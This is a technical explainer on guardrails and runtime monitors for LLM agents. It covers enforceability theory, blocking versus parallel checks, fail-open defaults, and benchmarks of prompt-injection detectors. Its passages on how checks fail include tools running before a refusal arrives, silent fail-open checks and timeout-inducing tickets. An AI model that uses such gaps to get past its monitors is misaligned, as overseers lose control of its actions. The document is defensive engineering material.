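Even a perfect reference monitor can't enforce every rule. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) proved this for monitors that observe a program's steps one at a time and stop the program when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor can base its decision on everything the program has done so far, but not on what the program would do later or would have done with different data.

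For an agent, the steps are model calls, tool calls and messages to the user, and a run is a sequence of such steps. Write p(σ) for the statement that run σ is acceptable. Schneider showed that a monitor of this kind can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions:

1. The rule judges each run separately. A set of runs obeys the rule exactly when p(σ) is true for every run σ in the set.
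2. A bad beginning stays bad. If p(τ) is false for a finite run τ, it is also false for every run that starts with τ.
3. Every violation happens at a definite point. If p(σ) is false, p is already false for some finite beginning of σ.

The second condition holds because a program can end at any moment. If the monitor let an unacceptable run continue because a later step could make it acceptable, the program might end before that step.

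A rule that meets all three is called a safety property. It forbids some bad thing that a monitor can recognise when it is about to happen and that nothing can undo. "Safety" is a technical term here. "The agent never sends a message on a Tuesday" is a safety property, although breaking it may do no harm.

Schneider's example is a rule against sending a message after reading a file. The monitor needs one bit of memory to record whether the program has read a file, and it forbids sending once that has happened. A gate on the shop's tools could use one bit in the same way to forbid outside email once the agent has opened an account record.

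The converse of the theorem is false. A monitor can't enforce every safety property, because it also needs enough control over the program. Suppose the shop promises that no customer waits more than 30 seconds for a reply. This is a safety property, because nothing can repair the violation once 30 seconds have passed. But a gate can't enforce it by stopping the agent, because time keeps passing. If the rule were "the agent never makes more than ten model calls without replying", the gate could enforce it by refusing the eleventh call, though the customer still wouldn't have a reply.

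*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, makes this limit explicit by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. The shop's gate can prevent a model call, but it can't stop a customer from writing an injection into a ticket. It therefore can't enforce the rule "no ticket contains an injection", but it could enforce "no model call contains a ticket with an injection" if it could recognise injections reliably.

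An observer can report that a safety property failed and exactly where, but it can't enforce one because it has no control over any step. A gate corresponds to Schneider's monitor if it runs before every relevant step. A rewriting hook can do more than stop a run, and later work on monitors that edit a program's actions describes its limits.

### An account number in the context

The rule "no model call whose context contains an account number" meets all three conditions. First, whether a run breaks the rule depends only on that run. Second, once the framework has sent an account number to the provider, no later step can take it back. Third, every violation happens at a particular model call. The gate doesn't need a memory, because the current call's context contains everything it has to check.

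On ticket 4182, the gate allows the first two calls. The account lookup then adds the number, and the gate stops the run before the third call. This enforces the rule, but the customer gets no reply. A rewriting hook can satisfy the same rule by replacing the number with a placeholder, so the agent can make the third call and finish.

Both have to run after every component that adds text, and they have to cover every model call, which at the shop includes the summariser's own. Schneider notes that a program may have many ways to send a message, some deep in its code, and that the rule in his example holds only if the monitor's definition of sending includes them all.

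The word "contains" needs a definition too. A detector that searches for digits in the standard format would miss a number that a customer had spelled out in words or photographed. A gate that uses this detector would exactly enforce a slightly different rule, "no model call whose context contains text that matches this pattern". Schneider's theorem covers this pattern rule, but someone has to judge how close it is to the original rule.

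### An answer for the user

A gate can't enforce the rule "the user eventually gets an answer." Suppose the agent has made 50 model calls on ticket 4182 without replying. It may still reply after the next one. However long the run gets, the agent could still satisfy the rule, so the gate can never be certain of a violation. If it stops the run anyway, it guarantees that the user gets no answer. Rules like this, which any unfinished run can still satisfy, are called liveness properties.

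Schneider gives a commercial example. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can stop the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but it can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may do nothing.

A hook that can add steps has a better chance. In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that transform the sequence of a program's actions. The simplest, like Schneider's, can only stop the program. Others can suppress single actions without stopping it, or insert new ones, and an edit automaton can do all three. Agent frameworks also combine these powers. When agnt-core refuses a tool call, it suppresses the call and inserts an artificial result.

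Ligatti and colleagues set two standards for such a monitor. Soundness means that everything observable from outside obeys the rule. Transparency means that a run that already obeys the rule keeps its meaning. A hook that refused every model call would be a sound way to keep account numbers from the provider, but it would also block the thousands of calls that contain none. They call enforcement that is only sound "conservative". "Precise" enforcement also requires the monitor to pass on each action of an acceptable run, unchanged, before it processes the next.

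That last requirement suits agents, because an agent can't continue until it has the result of a model call or an account lookup. A hook that held back the lookup until it knew how the run would end would wait forever. An email is easier to hold if the agent doesn't need to know whether it has gone out. In *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002), Bauer, Ligatti and Walker describe a monitor in a market that holds back a customer's action of taking apples until the payment arrives, then releases both together. The shop could hold a refund in the same way until the agent had recorded a reason for it.

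The extra powers don't automatically let a monitor enforce more rules precisely. Bauer and colleagues proved that if a program may perform any actions in any order and stop at any time, even an edit automaton can precisely enforce only safety properties. To enforce more, the monitor needs some advance guarantee about the program. For instance, if every run must end with a recognisable stop signal, the monitor can wait for it and insert whatever is missing. A timeout can serve as the signal for a program that loops forever.

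A hook in ADK's `after_agent_callback` can check whether the agent has replied and, if it hasn't, add "A colleague will answer this ticket". It can only add a message, because the agent may already have sent several others. (A comment in ADK's sample code wrongly describes the callback as replacing the agent's output, and a note below the sample corrects this.) But ADK runs the callback only after the agent completes successfully. The callback doesn't run after a crash, when an earlier callback has skipped the agent, or, in Python's usual mode, when other code has ended the run early. These include some of the cases where the user most needs the message.

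An agent that keeps looping never reaches that callback. To stop it, the shop could count model calls in `before_model_callback` and return the same sentence instead of making call 21. This normally ends the run, because the response requests no tool. The shop would then be enforcing a different rule, that the user gets an answer within 20 model calls. This would enforce the original rule conservatively but not precisely, because it would cut off an agent that was about to give a proper answer at call 21.

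The inserted sentence also barely counts as an answer, because a hook can't produce the correct reply to ticket 4182. If it could, the agent would be unnecessary. Bauer and colleagues make the general point that a monitor can't insert an action it has no means of producing, such as a signature made with someone else's private key.

Hooks that edit the context are also harder to combine than gates, which can only stop the run. When a team installs several gates and the framework runs them all, the run continues only if all their rules hold. Edit automata don't combine this way, because one may insert something that another forbids. At the shop, one hook might mask every account number, and a later hook might add an old ticket that contains one. The provider would then receive the number even though each hook did its own job correctly.

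### A secret that must not affect the reply

Suppose a field in each account record marks whether the shop is investigating the customer for fraud. The shop wants a rule that "the secret never influences the output", so that customers can't work out from a reply whether they are under investigation. An agent can reveal the field without mentioning it, so a filter for the word "fraud" wouldn't be enough.

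Suppose the customer on ticket 4182 is under investigation, and the agent writes "We need a few more days." If the warehouse is behind schedule and the agent would have written this to anyone, the field had no influence. If the agent would have written "Your refund is on its way" to a customer with a clean record, the reply depends on the secret. The steps of the actual run are identical in both cases, so a monitor that has only these steps can't give the right verdict in both. The rule therefore fails Schneider's first condition and isn't a safety property. An edit automaton has the same problem, because it too observes only one run.

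A hook could call the model a second time with the field reversed and compare the replies. It would then use information about a run that never took place, which Schneider's monitors don't have. He left open how much such information adds. The comparison would also be noisy, since a language model may word its reply differently given the same context twice.

Stopping some runs can even create a leak. Suppose a shop's agent sometimes promises a refund and sometimes asks for more time, whether or not the customer is under investigation. Customers can't tell from either reply whether the shop is investigating them. If the shop then adds a gate that blocks refund promises to anyone under investigation, a customer who reads "Your refund is on its way" knows that the shop isn't investigating them. Stopping runs can't break a safety property in this way, because if every run in a set is acceptable,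 the ones that remain are too.

A hook can enforce a stricter rule that implies the one the shop wants. "No model call may have the fraud field in its context" is a safety property, like the rule about account numbers. If the field also has no other route to the reply, it can't influence the model. Provenance labels apply the same idea more selectively by tracking which text came from a secret source.

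The hook has to treat both values alike. A gate that stopped the run only when the field was "yes" would leave investigated customers without a reply, and the missing replies would reveal the investigations. A rewriting hook that deletes the field from every record avoids this and lets the agent finish the ticket. But the agent then can't use the field for legitimate purposes, such as passing an investigated customer's ticket to the fraud team.

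## Slow checks and failed checks

A hook can stop an action only if it returns its answer before the agent acts. A search for digits finishes almost instantly, but a check that asks another language model can take several seconds, and one that depends on an outside service will sometimes get no answer. Developers therefore have to decide what the agent does while it waits, and what it does if the answer never comes.

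### Waiting for the answer or starting without it

With a blocking check, the framework waits for the result before calling the model. With a parallel check, it starts both at once and stops the agent if the check rejects the request. Suppose an employee asks the shop's agent to email a customer's address to an outside courier, which the shop forbids. In this illustration, the check takes 900 ms, the model takes 600 ms to request the email tool, and the tool takes 200 ms to send the email.

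| Time | Blocking check | Parallel check | Parallel check, tools held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Check starts | Check and model call start | Check and model call start |
| 600 ms | Check still running | Model requests the email and the tool starts | Model requests the email and the framework waits |
| 800 ms | Check still running | The email has gone | Framework still waiting |
| 900 ms | Check refuses, so the model call never happens | Check refuses and the run stops | Check refuses, so the tool never runs |

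With the parallel check, the run ends with an error, but the courier already has the address. Anyone who reads the log later could easily assume that a blocked request had no effect.

Parallel checks are attractive because most requests are harmless. If the check approves the email, the tool starts at 600 ms with a parallel check and at 1,500 ms with a blocking one. If the check runs in parallel but the tools wait for its result, the tool starts at 900 ms, only 300 ms later than with no check. But the context still goes to the model provider before the check finishes, so this method can't enforce a rule that no account number may leave the shop. It also holds back only the tools that the framework runs, not those that some providers run themselves during the model call.

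### The dispute over OpenAI's default

Input guardrails in OpenAI's Agents SDK have long run in parallel with the agent, including its tool calls. rach (2025) objected early on in *Wait to run the Agent first step until Input guardrails is complete*, a proposed change to version 0.0.7. In rach's example, a guardrail forbids deleting files, but the agent has access to the file system and could delete one before the guardrail finishes. A maintainer replied that the SDK was behaving as intended and documented. Developers who wanted the check to finish first could run it in ordinary Python code before starting the agent.

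That takes only a few lines, but a developer has to know they are necessary. Users kept reporting the behaviour as a bug. Issue 889 in the SDK's public tracker was about a file-search tool that ran even though the guardrail had tripped. In another report, *Input guardrail tripwire allows tool execution to continue after exception is raised*, adeelmc wrote that the guardrail in version 0.1.0 raised its error correctly, but OpenAI's traces showed tools running afterwards.

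Parallel checks carry an unavoidable risk that a tool will start before the refusal arrives. In adeelmc's report, however, the tools ran after the framework had already received the refusal, so reducing latency can't justify running them.

In October 2025 the maintainers declined a proposal to make the checks sequential. They later added an option, `run_in_parallel`, that lets each developer choose. Parallel execution stayed the default to reduce latency. A contributor, RVV-karma, wrote documentation for the option, to be published once it shipped in version 0.5.x. The documentation recommended blocking to save money and prevent race conditions, where the result depends on which of two tasks finishes first.

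Later releases shortened the time between a refusal and the end of the run. NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.8.0*, a copy of the release notes, lists a fix that cancels the model task when a parallel guardrail trips. NewReleases' *pypi openai-agents 0.14.1* lists another that stops streamed runs from executing tools once the SDK has detected the refusal. Neither fix can undo an action the agent has already taken, such as sending an email.

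Version 0.8.0 also moved ordinary synchronous Python tools onto worker threads. Python can't forcibly stop a thread that has started, so an email function already running when the guardrail trips would probably still finish. Before that version, a synchronous tool occupied the thread that also handled the guardrail's result, so the SDK couldn't process a refusal until the tool returned.

OpenAI's November 2026 guide recommends a blocking check when starting the main agent would be too costly or risky. Its sample sets `runInParallel` to false, but the guide doesn't state the default. In March 2026, the JavaScript documentation gave parallel as the default and warned that tools may already have run when the guardrail trips. OpenAI's *Release process/changelog* lists no change to the default, but it covers Python versions only up to 0.13.0, and OpenAI (2026) released version 0.26.0 on 24 November.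 A developer who needs a blocking check should set the option explicitly.

The SDK also has tool guardrails that run before a tool executes, so a developer could write one that waits for the input check's result. The model would still start immediately, but the email function couldn't run until the check finished.

### Checks beside a gateway's model call

LiteLLM is a gateway that passes model calls to many providers. Its undated *Custom Guardrail* page describes three modes for a check. `pre_call` runs before the model call, `during_call` runs alongside it, and `post_call` runs on the response.

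According to LiteLLM, a `during_call` check can reliably block, but its edits may arrive after the request has left. The same function can run in all three modes, so it is easy to choose the wrong one for a function that edits text. Suppose the shop uses a function in `pre_call` to replace account numbers with a placeholder, and someone changes the mode to `during_call` to get faster replies. The function still finds every number and returns the masked text, but the provider may receive the original.

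The provider receives the number even when a check in `during_call` successfully blocks the call. The block can still keep the model's response from the agent if the gateway withholds that response until the check finishes. In the courier example, the agent would then never receive the request for the email tool. A parallel check at a gateway can therefore be safer than one that runs beside the whole agent, because it overlaps with a single model call and no tool can run in the meantime.

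Streaming creates a similar problem for checks on the model's response. A gateway that streams a response passes on the text as the model produces it. LiteLLM runs custom `post_call` checks on the assembled response after the client has received all of it. Such a check can log that a reply contained another customer's address, but the reader already has the address.

LiteLLM's built-in checks that use its standard interface, such as the one for Amazon Bedrock, do the opposite by default. The gateway holds the whole response until it passes the check. Two checks with the same `post_call` setting can therefore protect very differently. OpenAI's *Examples*, a page of sample programs for its Guardrails library, labels the corresponding choices "Streaming (fast)" and "Blocking (slow)".

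LiteLLM also has a hook that processes the pieces as they arrive, and a setting that withholds some trailing characters so that a match isn't split across two pieces. A few dozen characters would be enough for an account number. A check for whether a reply misleads the customer needs the full text, since the answer may depend on the last sentence. Buffering matters less for tool calls, because a framework normally needs the complete arguments before it can run the tool.

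### Corrections that arrive a turn late

Voice agents can't wait long for a check, because callers notice pauses. LiveKit's *How to Build a Background Observer for Voice AI Guardrails*, an undated guide for its voice-agent framework, describes a check that doesn't block the agent. In its example, a fast model, GPT-4.1 mini, handles support calls for a ride-sharing company while the larger GPT-4.1 checks the conversation in the background.

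1. The caller speaks, and the framework adds the transcribed words to the conversation.
2. The background code sends the caller's last ten turns to the larger model, which looks for five things, including immediate danger and attempted fraud.
3. The agent answers the caller without waiting.
4. If the larger model finds a problem, the code adds an instruction to the agent's context, such as to contact the safety team.
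5. The agent receives the instruction at its next turn.

LiveKit calls this component an observer, but it changes the context, so it works as a late rewriting hook that can't stop anything. An instruction that arrives one turn late may still help a caller in danger, but if the claim is fraudulent, an agent with a refund tool may already have issued the refund.

In the sample code, the larger model also reads only the caller's words, so it would miss an injection in a tool result. The code adds each type of instruction at most once per call, which keeps the context short, but a second emergency later in the conversation would produce no new instruction. If one agent hands the call to another during the check, the instruction goes to whichever agent is active when the check finishes.

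OpenAI also uses delayed checks on its own platform. According to *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, its safety reasoning model takes too much time and computing power to examine everything, so smaller classifiers select the content it assesses. In some circumstances the model runs asynchronously, so that users get a quick answer and OpenAI can still intervene if the model finds something unsafe. Intervening later makes sense when the remedy is to cut off a conversation, but an agent's email would need a faster check.

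### How long checks take

Most published figures come from the companies that supply the checks. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* reports times for a check in its Guardrails library, which asks a language model whether a conversation contains an attempt to get around the agent's rules. The benchmark used 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. WhyLabs' *Benchmarks*, published by March 2025, covers small classifiers that handled one request at a time on an AWS c5.xlarge, a modest server without a graphics processor. The vendor Alice reports times for its own service.

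| Check | Who measured it | Typical time | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak check with GPT-4.1 mini (the default) | OpenAI | 1,538 ms (median) | 2,089 ms |
| Jailbreak check with GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 2,998 ms (median) | 4,204 ms |
| Jailbreak check with GPT-5 mini | OpenAI | 7,055 ms (median) | 11,579 ms |
| Jailbreak check with GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7,370 ms (median) | 12,218 ms |
| Toxicity classifier | WhyLabs | 102 ms (average) | 143 ms |
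| Alice's service | Alice | 69 ms (average) | 119 ms |

Differences in method can't explain the large gap in speed between the language models and the other checks, but they may explain the smaller gaps. GPT-5 mini was nearly as slow as GPT-5, so choosing a smaller model doesn't guarantee a much faster check. OpenAI also found that leaving out the written explanation reduced the median time by 18% to 67%, depending on the model, and by 40% on average.

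When a blocking check runs before every model call, the total delay grows with the number of calls. Ticket 4182 needs four calls, so OpenAI's default jailbreak check would add about six seconds, and Alice's service would add about 0.3 seconds. The coding sessions that Zhu and colleagues studied averaged about 82 model calls, so the jailbreak check would add roughly two minutes. That estimate may be too low, because checks generally take longer on longer text. The benign conversations in OpenAI's benchmark had only five turns each, probably far less text than a coding agent usually sends.

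A check could save time by reading only the text added since the previous call, but it would then miss an instruction split across two messages.

Independent tests leave out some of the delay that a user would notice. For *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a project in partnership with NVIDIA, Artificial Analysis sent 450 prompts to each model, one at a time. It ran nearly all the models on powerful B200-class graphics processors and measured the times on the same machine. Those times therefore exclude network delay and any wait behind other requests. The exception was OpenAI's moderation service, which the testers could reach only over the internet, so its time isn't directly comparable with the others. The prompts also didn't include tool results or long conversations, and Artificial Analysis says future tests should cover tool calls and conversations with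 several turns.

### When the check itself fails

When a developer sets a time limit, a check that exceeds it fails. Suppose the shop sets the limit for OpenAI's default jailbreak check at 2,089 ms, its 95th-percentile latency, so that one check in twenty times out. If the delays are independent, about 19% of tickets with four model calls would have at least one timeout (1 − 0.95⁴). A fail-closed check would stop those tickets because of a delay alone, and a fail-open check would let them through with at least one unchecked call. The shop needs a longer limit or a faster check before it chooses between failing closed and failing open.

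OpenAI's Guardrails library, a separate package from the Agents SDK, fails open by default. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, if a guardrail can't run, the library reports that the guardrail didn't trip, and execution continues. Setting `raise_guardrail_errors=True` makes the library raise an error instead. The documentation listed this default in autumn 2025 and still did in February 2026, when the TypeScript edition had the same default.

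OpenAI calls the default "fail-safe" and the strict mode "fail-secure". Makers of electric door locks call a lock fail-safe if it opens when the power goes out, so that people can leave. Similarly, the fail-safe default lets the agent continue when a check doesn't complete, although a developer could read the name as a promise that the agent will stop.

The quickstart's example of a failure is an invalid model name, which shows the main danger of failing open. Unlike a brief outage, which leaves a few calls unchecked, a wrong name makes every check fail until someone notices, as could also happen if a provider retired the detector's model. The agent would keep working normally, and an application that looks only at whether the guardrail tripped would see the same result as for harmless text. Mend's *Error handling* describes a similar library that also continues by default when a check fails.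 It has a separate field, `execution_failed`, that an application can use to raise an alarm.

Some checks fail open because of a small detail in the code. LiveKit's sample logs a warning when it can't read the larger model's verdict, then continues as if there were no violation. In the sample from OpenAI's current guide, the guardrail trips only if the verdict is exactly `true`, so a missing verdict counts as a pass. By contrast, LiteLLM's sample blocks the call on any exception. It gives an outside checking service five seconds to answer, and a timeout should also block the call. If that service used GPT-5 at the speed OpenAI measured, more than half of all requests would fail.

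LangChain advises developers to handle middleware errors gracefully so that they don't crash the agent. This is sensible for a logger, since a full disk shouldn't stop the support desk. A developer who follows the advice for a gate might catch every error and return nothing, in which case LangChain continues with the model call. But a gate can fail closed without crashing the agent. LangChain's `before_model` hook can return a message and jump to the end of the run, so the customer could get "A colleague will answer this ticket" without the model being called.

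Raising an error doesn't always reliably stop a step either. Arcjet's *OpenAI Agents agent guard*, a vendor's guide to adding its checks to the Agents SDK, warns that the SDK's default tool error handler may suppress the error. Arcjet's component returns an explicit rejection instead, and developers can set it to do the same when the check is unavailable. Since version 0.8.0, the SDK can also report a local MCP tool's failure to the model as text instead of ending the run, as it did before. If the shop had put a policy lookup in such a tool, the model would decide whether to go ahead after a failed lookup.

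### Choosing by what the shop can undo

The argument for failing open is that the check itself can break. If all the shop's agents depend on one detector, an outage stops them all, and almost all the customers left waiting are harmless. A detector that misses many attacks may also prevent too little damage to justify these outages.

Failing closed is safer when an attacker can cause the failure. An attacker might write a ticket so long that the detector times out, with the injection near the end. A check that fails open would let this ticket through, while one that fails closed would leave it unanswered. A flood of such tickets could still keep the support desk busy.

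A reasonable rule for both slow and failed checks is to let a step go ahead without the check's result only if the shop can undo the step's effects. Neither always blocking nor always proceeding suits every step of the same run.

| Step | Can the shop undo it? | While the check runs | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the shop's own help pages | There is nothing to undo | Go ahead | Go ahead and record the failure |
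| Save a draft reply for an employee | Yes, by deleting the draft | Go ahead | Go ahead and mark the draft as unchecked |
| Send an account record to the model provider | No | Wait | Stop, or remove the record first |
| Email a customer or pay a refund | Not reliably | Wait | Stop and pass the ticket to an employee |

Even an agent that can only read records sends them to the provider, so judging the agent by its tools alone would miss the third row.

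In its current guide to authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI similarly tells developers to check each sensitive tool call before it runs and to fail closed if the review times out or becomes unavailable, although its Guardrails library continues by default. Failing closed doesn't have to discard the agent's work, because the Agents SDK can pause a run for a person's approval, store its state and resume it later. A refund, for example, could wait for an employee while the detector is down.

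The right setting can change even if the check stays the same. If the shop later decides to send drafts automatically after an hour, saving a draft needs the same setting as sending an email.

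## How a check decides whether context is acceptable

A well-placed hook can read the injected sentence by the second call for ticket 4182, but it still has to distinguish that sentence from an ordinary complaint. It does this with a detector, which can be a fixed rule, a trained classifier or a second language model. Every detector misses some text it should catch and flags some harmless text, and adjusting it to reduce one error usually increases the other.

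NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, offers all three kinds. Developers list the checks, which NVIDIA calls rails, in a configuration file. According to NVIDIA's undated page *Guardrails Configuration*, input rails process user messages, retrieval rails process documents found by a search, and execution rails process tool calls. Dialog rails cover the flow of the conversation, and output rails cover the model's responses. The text of ticket 4182 is a tool result, so the shop would have to check it with an execution rail.

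### Fixed rules

A fixed rule compares the text with something its author wrote in advance, often a pattern. Grafana's pattern for US Social Security numbers, `\b\d{3}-\d{2}-\d{4}\b`, matches groups of three, two and four digits separated by hyphens. The hook searches the text for the pattern, finds any matches and their positions, and then refuses the call or replaces the matches.

StackOne, a vendor that published an open-source detection library, says its pattern matching takes about 1 ms. According to Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, NeMo's pattern check and its check for personal data also run without calling a language model or an outside service, so the text stays on the company's own servers.

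The errors are easy to predict. The pattern misses a Social Security number written with spaces, and it matches an order number that happens to have the same format. Patterns work much less well for injections, because people can phrase an instruction in countless ways. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a set of keywords and patterns for common attack phrases, which caught only 3.5% of the attacks in their main test. The set raised no false alarms in that test, but it flagged 22.9% of a separate set of harmless prompts about topics such as security and system prompts. They included these rules as a lower bound, so a more careful set might do better.

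A rule can also check something other than wording. NeMo has a rule based on perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. NVIDIA's sample configuration sets one threshold at 89.79 for the text's length divided by its perplexity, and another at 1,845.65 for the perplexity of the text's beginning or end. Other rules limit the size of a tool result or accept documents only from listed sources. A list of allowed sources wouldn't help with ticket 4182, because a stranger wrote the text but it comes from the shop's own ticket system, which has to be on the list.

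### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a model, usually a small one, that its developers trained on examples labelled harmless or hostile. PromptGuard 2 is part of LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of checks that Meta built for agents and uses itself. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, describe two versions, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. A check on a long tool result works as follows:

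1. The software divides the text into segments of up to 512 tokens.
2. The classifier gives each segment a score between 0 and 1.
3. The software compares the highest score with a threshold.
4. If the score is above the threshold, the hook drops the text or stops the run.

The larger version takes 92 ms per segment on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and the smaller one takes 19 ms. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) reports that some other classifiers cut off long text instead of dividing it. Those classifiers would not process an injection at the end of a long ticket.

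How well a check works depends on its threshold as well as its classifier. Liu tested PIGuard, an open classifier from 2025, on tool results from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. At its default threshold of 0.5, PIGuard caught about 73% of the injections but also flagged 20% of the harmless results. When Liu raised the threshold until PIGuard flagged only 1% of the harmless results, it caught 2% of the injections.

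Developers usually set a threshold by running the classifier on harmless samples and allowing a certain share of false alarms. *PVDetector* (2026) used 100 harmless queries per agent and allowed at most 1%, or one alarm. With a sample this small, a classifier with an actual false-alarm rate of 3% would still pass about one time in five.

A threshold that works on one kind of text may fail on another. The model card for NeuralTrust's open classifier, *Prompt Guard OSS Small* (2026), reports false-alarm rates of 33.9%, 36.9% and 83.4% on three outside test sets and advises users to reset the threshold using their own traffic. Commercial classifiers have the same problem. Google sells one as part of Model Armor, and Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists a new version on 18 September 2026 that addresses reported false positives. A false-alarm rate that a customer measured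 in August may not hold for that version. Ten days after the new version, Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* announced a preview of exclusion rules, which let customers use word lists and patterns to prevent particular false alarms.

A classifier that reads only the text lacks information it may need. "Send the reply to my sister's address" could be a customer's honest request or part of an attack. The original PromptGuard was designed to detect any attempt to change an agent's goal, but Chennabasappa and colleagues found that it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about the user's intent or the application's purpose. They therefore limited PromptGuard 2 to detecting explicit attempts to override a model's instructions.

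### A second model as judge

A judge is a language model that receives the text and written instructions about what to reject. NeMo's version, called self-check, puts the user's input into a prompt, asks a model whether to block it, and blocks it if the answer is yes. The sample prompt in NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* tells the model to block input that contains code, garbled language or a request for personal information, among other things. At the shop, this prompt could block a customer's message that includes an error pasted from the checkout page. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Catalog* says developers should use the sample prompts only as a starting point.

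The result depends heavily on the judging model. NVIDIA's *Self Check* recommends a purpose-built safety model if the chosen one doesn't reliably follow the prompt. Models that reason at length can also reach the token limit before answering. NeMo's default limit is 1,024 tokens, and NVIDIA tells developers to set one that covers both the reasoning and the final yes or no.

Unlike most classifiers, a judge can easily take the user's request into account. In Liu's tests, Liu gave a judge the request and one tool result, and asked whether the result was an attempt to make the assistant do something the user hadn't asked for. Liu computed a score by comparing the model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No", so a judge can have a threshold too.

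LlamaFirewall's judge, AlignmentCheck, examines what the agent does rather than what it reads. It receives the user's request, the agent's earlier steps and its latest action, and returns an observation, its reasoning and a true-or-false verdict. In a sample run, two checks took 860 ms and 1,490 ms. Llama 4 Maverick, the best of the judging models Meta tried, caught over 83% of the attacks in Meta's own test with a 2.5% false alarm rate, while much smaller models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters, raised many more false alarms.

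A judge tends to miss what its instructions don't mention. Liu asked judges about actions. On BIPIA, a set of injections hidden in emails, tables and code, one judge caught 61% to 69% of the attacks involving code but only 1% of those meant to distort the answer to the user's question. Liu tried only one prompt, so a judge with a broader prompt might catch more of the attacks on answers, perhaps with more false alarms.

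A judge is also a language model, so an injection in the text it reads can influence its verdict. To reduce this risk, Chennabasappa and colleagues keep tool results out of AlignmentCheck's input and scan the rest with PromptGuard 2 before AlignmentCheck reads it.

| Detector | What it takes in | What it returns | Time per check | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Text, its size or its source | Match or no match, often with the position | About 1 ms | Misses other wordings; flags harmless text that looks similar |
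| Classifier | A segment of text, often up to 512 tokens | A score | About 4 to 140 ms | Misses attacks, and flags harmless text, in formats unlike its training data |
| Judge | Text, instructions and sometimes the user's request | Yes or no, sometimes with reasons | About 1 to 7 s | Misses what the instructions leave out; hostile text can influence it |

### What recent tests found

Chennabasappa and colleagues tested LlamaFirewall on AgentDojo's 97 tasks. They used recorded runs of ten language models, each with and without an injection in the tool results, and checked what the detectors would have flagged. If a detector flagged a harmless run that had succeeded, they counted the task as failed.

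| Detector | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86M) | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

Together, the two checks prevented 90% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. They also stopped about 10% of the harmless tasks that the agents would have completed, a loss that Chennabasappa and colleagues call modest. PromptGuard 2 alone stopped only 1.5% of those tasks.

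The protection may be somewhat weaker than these figures suggest. All the attacks used the same template. The scoring also counted an attack as prevented if a detector flagged the run at any point, apparently even after the agent had done what the attacker wanted. And because the runs were recordings, they can't show what an agent would have done after a check removed a tool result.

In October 2026, Liu compared fifteen classifiers and two judges on tool results, using AgentDojo, BIPIA and τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. To get harmless results, Liu ran the correct tool calls for each task without a language model or any injected text. Liu counted a task as blocked if the detector flagged any of its results. The table gives false alarms at each detector's default threshold and detection at the threshold that would flag 1% of harmless text in the same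 test.

| Detector | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
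| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Judge (Llama 3.1 8B) | not given | not given | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

A team choosing a detector by its BIPIA score would pick PIGuard, but on AgentDojo PIGuard caught almost no attacks and would have blocked most of the harmless tasks. Among the results it flagged was a message confirming a password change, which it gave the maximum score.

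Liu traced PIGuard's BIPIA score to its training data, which contains 1,116 full BIPIA inputs. The data also contains most of the attack sentences that Liu planted in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52% of the planted attacks whose sentences were in its training data and 56% of the others, so training on them didn't help. Horizon-Labs, whose developers trained it on documents and tool results with planted instructions, did best on both agent simulations, although Liu found no overlap between its training data and the tests.

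The input format can affect a classifier's verdict even when the text stays the same. Sheltron, another classifier, accepts a tag for the type of text. When Liu tagged harmless τ-bench results as tool results instead of "other", Sheltron's false-alarm rate fell from 85.6% to 4.4%. A hook that passes the detector only the text would lose this benefit.

A shop has three quite different estimates of how many attacks on its agent Meta's classifier, PromptGuard 2, would catch. It caught 97.5% at a 1% false-alarm rate in Meta's private English test, 69.4% in Liu's AgentDojo test and 57.9% on τ-bench. The τ-bench figure is probably the most relevant to ticket 4182 because that test used customer-service tools, although Liu hid the attacks in product names rather than in customers' messages.

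Shire and Kim studied false alarms more closely, using single prompts rather than agents, so they have no figures for task success. Their best classifier caught nearly all the attacks in the main test and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. But it flagged 31% of 872 harmless prompts they had selected from public collections for topics such as security and prompt design.

Changing the threshold didn't solve this. Across five training runs for each of three classifiers, no threshold kept good overall accuracy while flagging at most 10% of those prompts. In one run of the best classifier, about a third of the harmless prompts in the full set scored 0.9 or higher for hostility, as high as real attacks. The shop would have far fewer false alarms because most of its tickets are about parcels, but a security company's support desk might not.

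Scores on fixed sets of attacks, like all of these, overstate the protection against attackers who adapt to the detector.

### What a small false-alarm rate does to a long task

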